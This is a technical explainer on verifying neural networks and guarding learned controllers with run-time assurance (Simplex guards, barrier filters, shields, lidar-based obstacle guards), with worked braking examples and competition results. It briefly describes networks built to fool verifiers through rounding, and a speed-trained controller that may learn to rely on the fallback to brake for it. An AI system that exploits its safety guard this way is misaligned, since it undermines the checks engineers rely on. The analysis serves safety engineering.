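| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after slight changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after slight changes to the pixels | 123 of 200 |
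| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after slight changes to the pixels | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all pixels | 18 of 18 |

The largest network in the table was among the easiest to verify, so parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. It depends more on how many nonlinear units the verifier cannot settle from the bounds, which in turn depends on how many inputs may vary and by how much. Bensalem and colleagues similarly describe robustness methods as limited either in the number of neurons or in the number of inputs that may change. The share of problems solved also reflects how people chose them. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, excludes images that a basic method could already verify, so an engineer can't take 80 percent as the chance of success on a new network.

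Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect. One tool gave 955 incorrect answers because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. Another gave 94 and a third gave 58, while the winner gave one. The count includes missing counterexamples, so many of these errors were not false proofs. But false proofs are harder to catch, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and depend on another tool to find a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's proposers had removed images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. The competition's results don't show whether ACT has a better method for transformers or some of its proofs are wrong.

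Some benchmarks have known answers. One consists of 100 networks that encode logic puzzles, using a construction inspired by the one in Katz and colleagues' proof. Another contains counterexamples placed where the usual search methods tend to miss them, and the winner's only error was on this benchmark.

A verifier could also produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check, so engineers would have to trust only the checker. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. The proofs seem increasingly useful, because two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, with an AI coding assistant in two months. Vibecheck had no recorded errors, but this is again a test result and doesn't prove that the tool is correct.

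### A network in a loop with a physical model

The ACAS Xu proofs concern single advisories. They don't establish that two aircraft will stay apart, which depends on how both move after each advisory and what the network advises next. To prove something about the whole encounter, engineers combine the network $f$ with a physical model $g$ that gives the next state from the current state and the network's command. They then compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in after each step:

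$$R_{k+1} = \{\, g(x, f(x)) : x \in R_k \,\}.$$

If none of the reachable sets up to step $k$ contains an unsafe state, the modelled system is safe through step $k$. Exact reachable sets quickly become too complicated to store, so verifiers enclose them in simpler shapes. These shapes include some states that the system can't reach, and the verifier computes the next step from those states as well.

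Suppose a network steers the cart back to the middle of an aisle. When the cart is $e$ metres off centre, the network commands a correction of $u = -0.5e$, so the new offset is $e + u = 0.5e$. If the cart starts within 1 metre of the centre, it is within a millimetre of it after ten steps. A verifier that uses intervals bounds $e$ and $u$ separately, with $e$ between $-1$ and 1 and $u$ between $-0.5$ and 0.5, so it bounds the new offset between $-1.5$ and 1.5. The interval grows by half at every step, and after ten steps it reaches 58 metres either side of the centre.

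More careful verifiers keep track of the relation between $e$ and $u$, so most of this growth cancels. Some error remains because a real network is only roughly linear. If each step adds an error $d$, and the system multiplies existing errors by $a$ at every step, the total after $k$ steps is

$$E_k = d\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{k-1}).$$

If $d$ is 1 centimetre and $a = 0.5$, the total never exceeds 2 centimetres. After 50 steps, it reaches half a metre with $a = 1$ and 11.6 metres with $a = 1.1$. Long proofs are therefore practical mainly for systems that correct their own errors. The verifier can reduce $d$ by cutting the starting set into smaller pieces, but halving the range of each of six state variables produces 64 pieces. Bensalem and colleagues also point out that verification gets harder when the physical system is highly nonlinear.

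The National Academies cite Verisig, a 2019 tool by Ivanov and colleagues for verifying such closed loops. It handles networks built from the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function $s$. Because $s' = s(1 - s)$, Verisig can rewrite the network as differential equations and analyse it together with the physics. CORA and NNV, two of the 2026 competitors, can also verify closed loops. Ladner and colleagues give the example of a network that has to keep a car at a safe distance for a given period. The two tools enclose states in zonotopes and star sets, shapes that preserve linear relations between variables.

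A camera in the loop adds another difficulty, because the physical model must also include the image the camera would record in each state. One competition benchmark uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Its designers attached an image generator to the front, so the combined network takes four numbers as input: the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading error, and two that represent variation in the surroundings. They asked whether the steering command stays within a margin of a simple linear formula, which an analysis of the loop could use in place of the network. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce from the stated ranges, but they may not cover the images a real camera would record.

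### What a proved property is worth

Most of the image benchmarks concern local robustness. A network is robust around an image $x$ if it gives the same label to every image $x'$ that differs from $x$ by at most $\delta$ in each pixel. If the cart's network labels a photograph of a crouching worker as a pallet, a robustness proof around that photograph shows that the network makes the same mistake on every copy altered by at most $\delta$ in each pixel. Robustness matters when someone might tamper with the images, but it is a poor substitute for a requirement that the network detect people.

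The changes are also very small. One benchmark goes beyond pixel noise and moves the camera, which is closer to what happens to a robot. The winner solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. At 2 metres per second and ten images a second, the cart's camera moves 20,000 times as far between images. The National Academies add that simple pixel changes often can't describe real shifts such as a change in the weather. They see more promise in generators that have learned what such shifts look like, although the proof then depends on the generator, as it does for the taxiing aircraft.

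A proof that assumes exact real-number arithmetic may also fail for the program that runs. Computers round, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations on their host machine, and used them to mislead verifiers. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

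These networks were built maliciously, and ordinary training probably seldom produces anything like them. For an honestly trained network, rounding should matter mainly when a property only just holds, so engineers can ask for a proof with some margin. A company that buys its network from a supplier has more reason to worry. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem for one family of robustness proofs.

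Existing verification methods cannot yet handle modern perception and language models. The National Academies put verification orders of magnitude behind current perception models and consider it infeasible to scale existing methods to meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. The 2026 results change this only a little. VGGNet-16 is large, but it is an old design with only 18 problems, some of which change a single pixel. The competition's object detector works on images of 52 by 52 pixels, and its transformers have at most three layers and classify only about 60 percent of unaltered images correctly. The sentence classifiers are meant for uses such as screening medical questions to a chatbot, but each reads 30 numbers that a separate language model has computed from the sentence, and the proofs don't cover that language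 model. Even with unlimited computing power, engineers would still lack a complete specification of a pedestrian or a harmless answer against which to verify a network.

### Designing for proof

Engineers can do better if they plan for verification before they train the network. In certified training, the training algorithm computes bounds on the network's outputs and penalises bounds that allow a wrong answer. Kaulen trained such networks for the competition on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. One network classified 83.5 percent of the test images correctly, and $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN proved that 66.0 percent are still classified correctly after any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a separately trained network of the same design were 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Tolerating larger changes therefore lowered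 ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. The proved percentages are also partly test results, because each proof covers only small changes to one test image, and a new image may not be covered by any of the proofs.

Certified training doesn't always make verification easy either. With a wider network for the smaller changes, the verifier proved the network robust on 60.3 percent of the images but ran out of time on another 14.3 percent, even with 1,000 seconds per image. The true share could be as high as 74.6 percent, so it is unclear whether the wider network is more or less robust than the narrower one. The way a network is written also affects how hard it is to verify. A tool named Relusplitter can rewrite a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify, because the bounds show fewer of its ReLUs to be always on or always off.

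Keeping networks small where safety depends on them also helps. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. Some of the properties to be checked limit how far small sensor errors can move the estimate, and others require it to stay in an expected range under stated conditions. Seven tools settled all 62 problems, and 17 of the properties were false, which engineers can learn before the network flies. On the cart, engineers could probably verify a small network that chooses a speed from five measurements, but the proof would assume that the measurements are right. If the camera network supplied the distance to the nearest person, that measurement would be only as reliable as the camera network.

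For closed loops, engineers can avoid the growth of reachable sets by using a certificate, which describes a region the system never leaves. In the aisle, the region could be every offset of up to 1 metre. One step takes the cart from anywhere in this region to an offset of at most half a metre, plus the 1-centimetre error, which is still inside. By induction the cart never leaves, so checking one step covers any number of steps. In general, a certificate is a function $V$ with a threshold $c$ that satisfies two conditions:

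1. Every state with $V(x) \le c$ is safe.
2. From every state with $V(x) \le c$, the next state also has $V \le c$.

For a complicated system, nobody may be able to write down a suitable $V$, so researchers train a network to represent it. The training doesn't have to be reliable, because a verifier then checks both conditions and rejects any $V$ that violates either one. Researchers can therefore use learning for the difficult search for $V$ and base the safety argument only on the check.

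The competition had 12 problems of this type, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Six certificates passed and six failed, and three tools got all 12 right. Another 80 problems concerned a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Its certificate is a Lyapunov function, which must also decrease at every step so that the drone both stays in the region and settles down. Two tools solved all 80, proving 68 properties and refuting 12, while the next best solved 9. These networks are tiny, with at most a few thousand parameters. To keep the drone problems tractable, their designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. The proofs therefore apply to the imitation, and someone still has to establish how closely a real drone matches it.

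## A learned controller behind a verified guard

A certificate for a closed loop has to account for every command the network might give, and existing proofs of this kind cover only tiny networks. Engineers can instead prove properties of a simpler controller, and let the network control the system only while the simpler controller could still take over and keep it safe.

### The Simplex architecture

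The Simplex architecture, the standard form of run-time assurance, has an unverified high-performance controller, a verified fallback controller, and a guard that decides which of them acts. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) gave an early account of it, and Lui Sha developed the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) summarises the 2001 paper's approach as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

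*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They run the fast one first, inside a small verified program that lets it rearrange items but not add, change or delete them. That small program also checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list.

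Engineers can check that a list is sorted correctly before anyone uses it, but they often cannot check that a steering command is the right one. Sha's guard therefore checks whether the fallback controller could still recover the system after the command. If recovery might fail, the guard rejects the command. Otherwise it allows the command, even though the command may not be the right one.

Let $S$ be the set of states from which the fallback controller keeps the system safe from then on, and let $F(x, u)$ be the state that follows state $x$ under command $u$. The guard admits $u$ only if

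$$F(x, u) \in S.$$

A system that starts in $S$ therefore stays in $S$, whatever the network outputs. The guard admits a command only after checking that it leads to a state in $S$, and when the guard rejects a command, the fallback controller keeps the system in $S$.

A state can be outside $S$ even if no harm has occurred yet. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

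Conventional aircraft already use the principle. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years when Sha wrote. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can stabilise it.

### Braking from 20 metres per second

Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Every 0.1 seconds, a learned controller proposes an acceleration of up to 3 metres per second squared. The fallback is full braking, which engineers have shown to deliver at least 6 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the guard admits full acceleration for one step and has to brake from the next. During that step the car covers

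$$20 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 0.1^2 = 2.015 \text{ metres}$$

and reaches 20.3 metres per second. Braking to a stop then takes

$$\frac{20.3^2}{2 \times 6} = 34.341 \text{ metres.}$$

The total is 36.356 metres, so the guard must take over once the gap is below about 36.4 metres.

A guard that checks the learned controller's proposal can sometimes wait longer before intervening. The car needs 35.3 metres if the controller proposes to hold the car's speed, and 34.3 metres if it proposes to brake at 3 metres per second squared. Each tenth of a second of delay before the brakes take effect adds about 2 metres.

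Now suppose the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 2 metres. A reading of 36.4 metres may mean a true gap of 34.4. If the guard admits full acceleration there, the car ends up 2 metres short of the room it needs and hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{2 \times 6 \times 2} = 4.9$ metres per second, or about 18 kilometres per hour. To prevent this, the guard has to take over at a reading of 38.4 metres. When the sensor errs in the other direction, the true gap at that reading is 40.4 metres, and the guard intervenes 4 metres earlier than necessary. (Engineers can add this margin only if they know the largest possible error, which is hard when the sensor relies on a learned component.)

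### Switching, filtering and shielding

A one-line formula describes $S$ for the car, but engineers may be unable to calculate $S$ for a more complex system, or may find only a small part of it. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which, at every step, the guard predicts the state after the proposed command and simulates the fallback manoeuvre from there. It admits the command if the simulated path stays safe and ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, such as standing still. The guard then depends on accurate prediction, which gets harder as the manoeuvre gets longer.

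With this method, even the fallback controller can be unverified. If that controller fails to find a safe path from the predicted state, the guard rejects the command and the system follows the last path that passed the check. A neural network could therefore propose the escape paths. The safety argument would rely on the simulation, the check, and the system's ability to follow a stored path.

A switch from the network's command to full braking is abrupt. A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention. It is a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary. For the car, with gap $d$ and speed $v$, a suitable choice is

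$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6},$$

the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully from now on. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

$$\dot h(x, u) + \alpha\, h(x) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary $h$ may fall quickly, but on the boundary it may not fall at all. At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the network's proposal $u_{\text{des}}$:

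$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x, u) + \alpha\, h(x) \ge 0,$$

with $u$ also limited to what the brakes and motor can do. If $u$ enters the equations of motion linearly, this is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. For the car, the condition simplifies to

$$u \le 6\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

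At 20 metres per second and a gap of 50 metres, $h$ is 16.7 metres. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the filter makes the car brake at 1 metre per second squared or harder, whatever the network proposes, and it starts to limit acceleration at a gap of 63.3 metres. With $\alpha = 10$, it does not intervene until the gap is 36.3 metres, and it requires full braking 3 metres later. That is a few centimetres too late for a filter that acts only every 0.1 seconds, because the condition assumes continuous control.

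Finding $h$ is the hard part. The gap alone doesn't work as $h$, because its rate of change is $-v$, which a new acceleration doesn't immediately affect, so the condition wouldn't limit the command. If $h$ is badly chosen, the optimisation may have no solution. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for such cases.

Some safety rules concern events over time, such as "the cart never enters the crossing while the gate is closed" or "after an alarm, the cart stays still until someone resets it". Temporal logic is a notation for such rules. A shield is a guard that a program derives from rules in this notation and a finite model of the system. Hobbs and colleagues note that reinforcement learning researchers often use the word for a guard that operates during training.

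Suppose the warehouse cart moves 0, 1 or 2 cells per step and can change its speed by at most one cell per step. If it has just moved two cells and is now in the last cell before the crossing, it has to move at least one more, which breaks the rule if the gate is closed. The program marks that state as lost, then marks any state from which no action is sure to avoid a lost one, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield blocks every action that could lead to a lost state, so it won't let the cart move two cells into the last cell before the crossing. If the gate can close without warning, the program has to cover the case where it does, so the shield enforces this limit at open gates too.

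| Form | What engineers must supply | What the guard does near the boundary | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, with $S$ calculated in advance | A verified fallback controller and the region it can keep safe | Replaces the proposal with the fallback's command | The calculated region may be much smaller than $S$ |
| Switching, with the fallback simulated at each step | A source of escape manoeuvres, a model and a small safe end set | Replaces the proposal with the fallback's command | The prediction must be accurate and finish in time |
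| Barrier filter | A function $h$ and equations of motion | Changes the proposal as little as possible | Nobody has a general way to find $h$ |
| Shield | Rules in temporal logic and a finite model | Blocks unsafe actions and leaves the rest | The number of states grows quickly |

### Needless interventions

A guard has to rely on the guaranteed braking rate, but brakes usually exceed it. If the car achieves 8 metres per second squared on a dry road, the guard could safely have waited until the gap was 27.8 metres before taking over, so any takeover between 27.8 and 36.4 metres was unnecessary in hindsight. A fallback that can only brake also interrupts a network that was about to steer around the obstacle. With a sideways acceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car can move 2 metres sideways in about 0.8 seconds, during which it travels about 16 metres along the road.

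Such interventions annoy passengers, wear out brakes and tempt people to switch the guard off. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighter aircraft shows how much work it takes to keep these interventions rare. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out. The pilot takes the role of the unverified controller. The fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and pulls up at 5 g. The guard predicts the path of this manoeuvre and takes over when the path meets the stored terrain profile plus a buffer.

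Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, less than two years after the system's introduction. A student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues don't count rescues and failures, so the case shows that the design can work but not how often it does.

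The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements from first to last as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. To define interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that a takeover is not a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remain before the manoeuvre would come too late. They also let pilots interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the system off. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. The car's guard is well within the 1.5-second limit. At 36.4 metres it acts 0.15 seconds before full braking at 6 metres per second squared would be too late, and on the dry road the figure is about 0.6 seconds.

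Designers also have to decide when the guard gives control back. If it does so as soon as the triggering condition ends, a car following another may chatter, alternating between hard braking and acceleration. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues write that barrier filters eliminate chatter because their output varies smoothly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) instead lists chatter as a weakness of these filters, because small fluctuations near the boundary can repeatedly turn the constraint on and off. Both claims may be right, since a filter that is smooth in an exact model can still react to sensor noise.

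### A network that steers a taxiing aircraft

In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269-17, its first standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, which is based on the Simplex architecture. The 2021 edition also allows for filters. The Assured Autonomy project page and *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describe a demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform in which Collins Aerospace followed the 2017 edition.

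A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the centreline, and this estimate guides the steering. The guard makes its own estimate with three conventional monitors. One uses satellite positioning, another finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns in images, and the last integrates acceleration measurements. A selector chooses the monitor with the highest confidence. Another program then predicts how far from the centreline the aircraft would stop, and commands the aircraft to move at normal speed, slow down or halt.

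The slow command is meant to prevent needless stops on the runway, which the designers count as a safety problem. At half the speed, an aircraft needs about a quarter of the braking distance. Slowing down also gives the network more time to improve its estimate and the monitors more time to reduce their uncertainty.

To provoke failures, the team trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, then trained it only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer reports that the guard intervened and kept the aircraft safe, but does not give the number of runs or any error rates. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that the design can handle a network trained in different light from that in which it operates, but weak evidence about other kinds of defect.

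Cofer also asks whether engineers can define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. The team generated the selector and the decision program from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness, but even a correct decision program can use the wrong aircraft position if the monitors are wrong. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites the group's later flight test of a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance.

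### Enlarging the admitted region

Designers can also reduce needless takeovers by calculating more of $S$. Jäger and colleagues do this for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path along a pavement. Its fallback is a conventional rule that steers towards a point further along the path. The states from which this rule can recover depend on how sharply the path bends, so a guard that uses one region for every possible bend can admit only states recoverable on all of them.

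Jäger and colleagues instead calculate a separate region $S_k$ in advance for each range of curvature $k$. During operation, the guard uses only the set $K$ of ranges that the robot may meet during a recovery:

$$S_{\text{now}} = \bigcap_{k \in K} S_k.$$

The fewer regions the guard has to intersect, the larger the result can be. Similarly, the car's guard could use 36.4 metres on wet roads and 27.8 on dry ones. But the judgement about the road surface would then become a trusted component, as the estimate of curvature is for the robot's guard.

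The robot's guard can also choose between two settings of the fallback. One recovers from more states, while the other returns to the path sooner. The guard admits a command if either setting could recover the robot. Jäger and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs with both settings available and 1,000 with each setting alone, reversing the robot's steering for three seconds in each run. With both settings, the robot was on average 0.44 metres off its path when the fallback took over, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the single settings. Having both settings gave the main controller about 8 percent more room than the better single setting did. The robot never exceeded the 1-metre limit.

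These simulations and the calculated regions used the same equations, which left out effects such as wheel slip. On the real robot, the guard had to predict further ahead to compensate. The table gives the largest deviation from the path, in metres, on circular tracks of three curvatures with injected faults.

| How far ahead the guard predicts | Wide-recovery setting | Quick-recovery setting | Both |
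|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 | 9.46 | 10.82 |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

At 0.5 seconds, the robot stayed within the limit in every takeover with either setting alone (41 takeovers with one and 45 with the other), but exceeded it in 3 of 43 with both. The larger admitted region seems to have removed some of the margin that the real robot needed. An unnecessarily small region implicitly protects against errors in the guard's model, so designers who enlarge the region have to replace that protection with an explicit margin.

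Jäger and colleagues then put a learned controller behind the guard. The controller was a neural network trained to imitate a person driving the robot. They set the prediction to 0.6 seconds, between the value that had sometimes failed and the one that had worked. In three runs on an urban course, the fallback took over once per run on average, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. These figures leave out takeovers at the start and end of each run, which Jäger and colleagues attribute to discontinuities.

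The paper's claim that the framework guarantees physical safety is too strong, because the calculation behind it uses simplified equations and a prediction time chosen by trial. Three successful takeovers show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the failure probability per takeover is below about 63 percent. The 70 takeovers at 0.75 seconds without a violation lower that bound to about 4 percent, if they are independent and resemble the failures of a real network. The results on computing time are stronger. Over more than 81,000 decisions, the guard took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, well within the 50 milliseconds available.

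### Whether the learned controller still needs assurance

Hobbs and colleagues write that a verified guard keeps the system safe regardless of the main controller, and that engineers can change that controller without repeating the verification. If so, the warehouse operator could retrain the network every month without affecting the safety argument. But they also say that run-time assurance is meant to increase confidence in safety, not to replace all confidence in the main controller. The mathematics supports the stronger claim, that the system stays safe regardless of the main controller, only if a safe fallback exists, the system can reach it in time, and it works when needed.

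A cart or a small drone can stop or land, so a fallback is easy to find. A spacecraft near another one can enter an orbit that keeps it at a safe distance without further thrust. An aeroplane may circle in a clear area, but only while its fuel lasts, so its fallback eventually has to include a landing. A car on a motorway has to reach the hard shoulder, because stopping in the lane is dangerous. To get there it must find gaps in traffic and change lanes, which requires much of the perception that designers wanted a learned component for.

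A fallback can also avoid one hazard but cause another. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area, the manoeuvre that avoids the ground may take it across the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most critical danger first and accepts that the aircraft may cross the boundary. An integrated design can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs considerably more to develop.

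Reaching the fallback in time depends on the surroundings as well as on the controller. If a person steps out 20 metres in front of the car, the car is outside $S$, even though the guard has admitted only safe commands. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would still hit the person at 12.6 metres per second under full braking. The guard therefore has to allow for someone stepping out wherever the view is blocked, and keep the car below about 14.6 metres per second there. Engineers have to specify what may appear, how close it may be and how fast it may move, and the proof holds only within those limits.

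The fallback also has to work when the guard calls on it. Sha lists what engineers must verify: faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part (which requires isolation), the simple part runs on time, and it functions correctly despite the faults. If the guard takes over $r$ times per hour and the fallback fails with probability $q$ each time, the rate of failures is

$$\lambda = r \times q.$$

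Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98 percent for Auto GCAS. If this means that it works in 98 of 100 emergencies, it greatly benefits pilots who rarely need it. But if a learned controller needed rescuing once an hour, the same system would fail to prevent a crash about once every 50 hours.

Frequent takeovers also reduce the performance that justified the learned controller. If the guard stops the cart for 30 seconds every five minutes, the cart loses a tenth of its working time. A network trained only to be fast may even learn to drive at full speed towards every obstacle and leave the braking to the fallback. Designers can discourage this by penalising takeovers during training.

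The learned controller therefore needs some assurance, but far less than it would need alone. For the cart, a sensible requirement might be at most one takeover in 1,000 hours. To meet a target of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, the fallback could then fail in at most one takeover in a million, and engineers would have to support that figure mostly by proof and conventional analysis. They could test whether the network meets its takeover limit by running it for about 3,000 hours without a takeover, which the fleet of 50 carts accumulates in less than four days. They would need to repeat this test after every monthly retraining, because a new version of the network can change $r$ even if the guard and fallback stay the same.

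## When the guard itself depends on uncertain perception

Engineers can allow for errors in a braking guard's distance readings by adding a safety margin. If the detector misses an obstacle entirely, there is no reading to add a margin to, and the car drives into the obstacle even though every proof about its brakes still holds.

Learned detectors sometimes miss obstacles completely. Connecting one to the guard makes the trusted part depend on an untrusted one, because the detector then determines whether the guard reacts. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby write that a system acts on a model of its world, and that in autonomous vehicles a learned perception system builds that model. They add that, from the viewpoint of dependability engineering, nobody can assure the model's accuracy. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers it reasonable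 to keep learned parts out of guards, since a guard needs more assurance than the learned sensor it checks, but such a guard still needs a way to detect obstacles.

### A separate detector with an easier task

To stop in time, a car only has to detect that something solid is ahead, though it has to tell a cyclist from a signpost to predict what each will do next. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) use this difference to build a guard in *Perception Simplex*. They require its detector never to overestimate the distance to an obstacle by more than a fixed error, and to locate the line on the road that the car can't cross without a collision. The detector doesn't have to identify the type of object. They found public investigation reports on four fatal crashes under autonomous control, and in all four the system had failed to detect an obstacle or had ignored it.

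The detector uses lidar, with lasers stacked so that the lowest beam hits the road. A conventional algorithm called Depth Clustering works upwards through the points and calculates the slope from each to the next. On a flat road the slope stays near zero, and a change of more than 10 degrees indicates an obstacle. If two beams hit a vertical surface, the slope between them is 90 degrees, so the algorithm always detects it. If only one beam hits the surface, detection depends on how steeply that point rises from the last point on the ground.

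From the beam angles and the height of the sensor, engineers can calculate how tall an obstacle must be for certain detection at each distance. The same group introduced this calculation in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022). It leads directly to a speed limit. If detection is certain from a distance $R$, and the car brakes at a rate $a$ after a delay $L$, it stops in time when its speed $v$ satisfies

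$$vL + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le R - m,$$

where $m$ is a safety margin. For the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high, Bansal and colleagues calculated a limit of 17.71 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour, in their simulator. This corresponds to certain detection from only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100. They assumed a delay of 0.01 seconds, which seems optimistic, because the guard's two programs took up to 0.048 seconds between them, not counting the wait for sensor data. With that delay the limit falls to about 17.4.

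The guard compares the obstacles the lidar detector finds with those the network finds. If the network has missed an obstacle that the car could hit before stopping, the guard applies the brakes.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data. It detected 7,402 of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, as judged by an automatic criterion. They inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes, which left no misses. This is encouraging, but many of the obstacles are the same objects in successive frames, so there were far fewer than 7,565 independent trials.

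They also ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at various speeds and distances. Below the speed limit, the guarded car did as well as a car that braked from the first moment, even though its network failed to detect the vehicle. Above the limit, it collided more often. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the same pattern to air taxis.

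### What the geometry misses

The calculation assumes that every beam that hits something solid returns a signal. Glass, mirrors, very dark surfaces and fog can violate this assumption. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The simulated sensor would therefore reach 10 metres in haze, and the speed limit would fall to about 12 metres per second. In dense fog the sensor would reach 1 metre, but its lowest beam first meets the road at 3.9 metres, so the algorithm would have no point on the ground to start from and could give no guarantee at any speed. The system also needs some way to recognise fog.

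The sensor can miss small objects that lie between its beams. At 21 metres, an obstacle has to be about 37 centimetres wide to guarantee that a beam from the simulated sensor hits it, and a person standing sideways may be narrower than that. Waymo's sensor has finer resolution, so an obstacle at 75 metres has to be only 17 centimetres wide.

The speed limit guarantees safety only for obstacles that are stationary or moving away. The analysis behind it covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground, and later steps that filter out false detections could remove a real obstacle. The guard also responds only to obstacles the network misses, so it doesn't prevent bad decisions about those the network detects. Once the network has detected a deer, the guard releases the brakes even if the car is about to hit it, because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into traffic. To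 cover bad decisions, designers would have to feed the lidar distances to a separate braking guard.

### Letting the guard use some learned outputs

A guard that brakes for everything solid will brake for a car parked in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces such stops by letting the guard and the network exchange information. The guard uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries to brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane, release the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignore anything further away. When the guard rejects a plan, it sends the network the constraint that the plan violated and requests a new one. It applies the brakes only if the new plan also fails the check.

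Under their rule, the guard must not use anything that the learned obstacle detector also relies on, such as preprocessed images, because one fault there could disable both detectors. It may use lane estimates that neither feed the obstacle detector nor depend on it. They prove that a guard that follows this rule still protects the car when the obstacle detector is the only part that fails.

They tested the first link in a driving simulator, in daylight, without other traffic, and made the network miss a stationary obstacle. Each figure is based on ten runs.

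| System | Obstacle in own lane: collisions | Obstacle near own lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Lane information clearly helped the car finish. The driving network in these tests could not accept constraints, so the second link was tested in another simulator with a different planner. In those tests, the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

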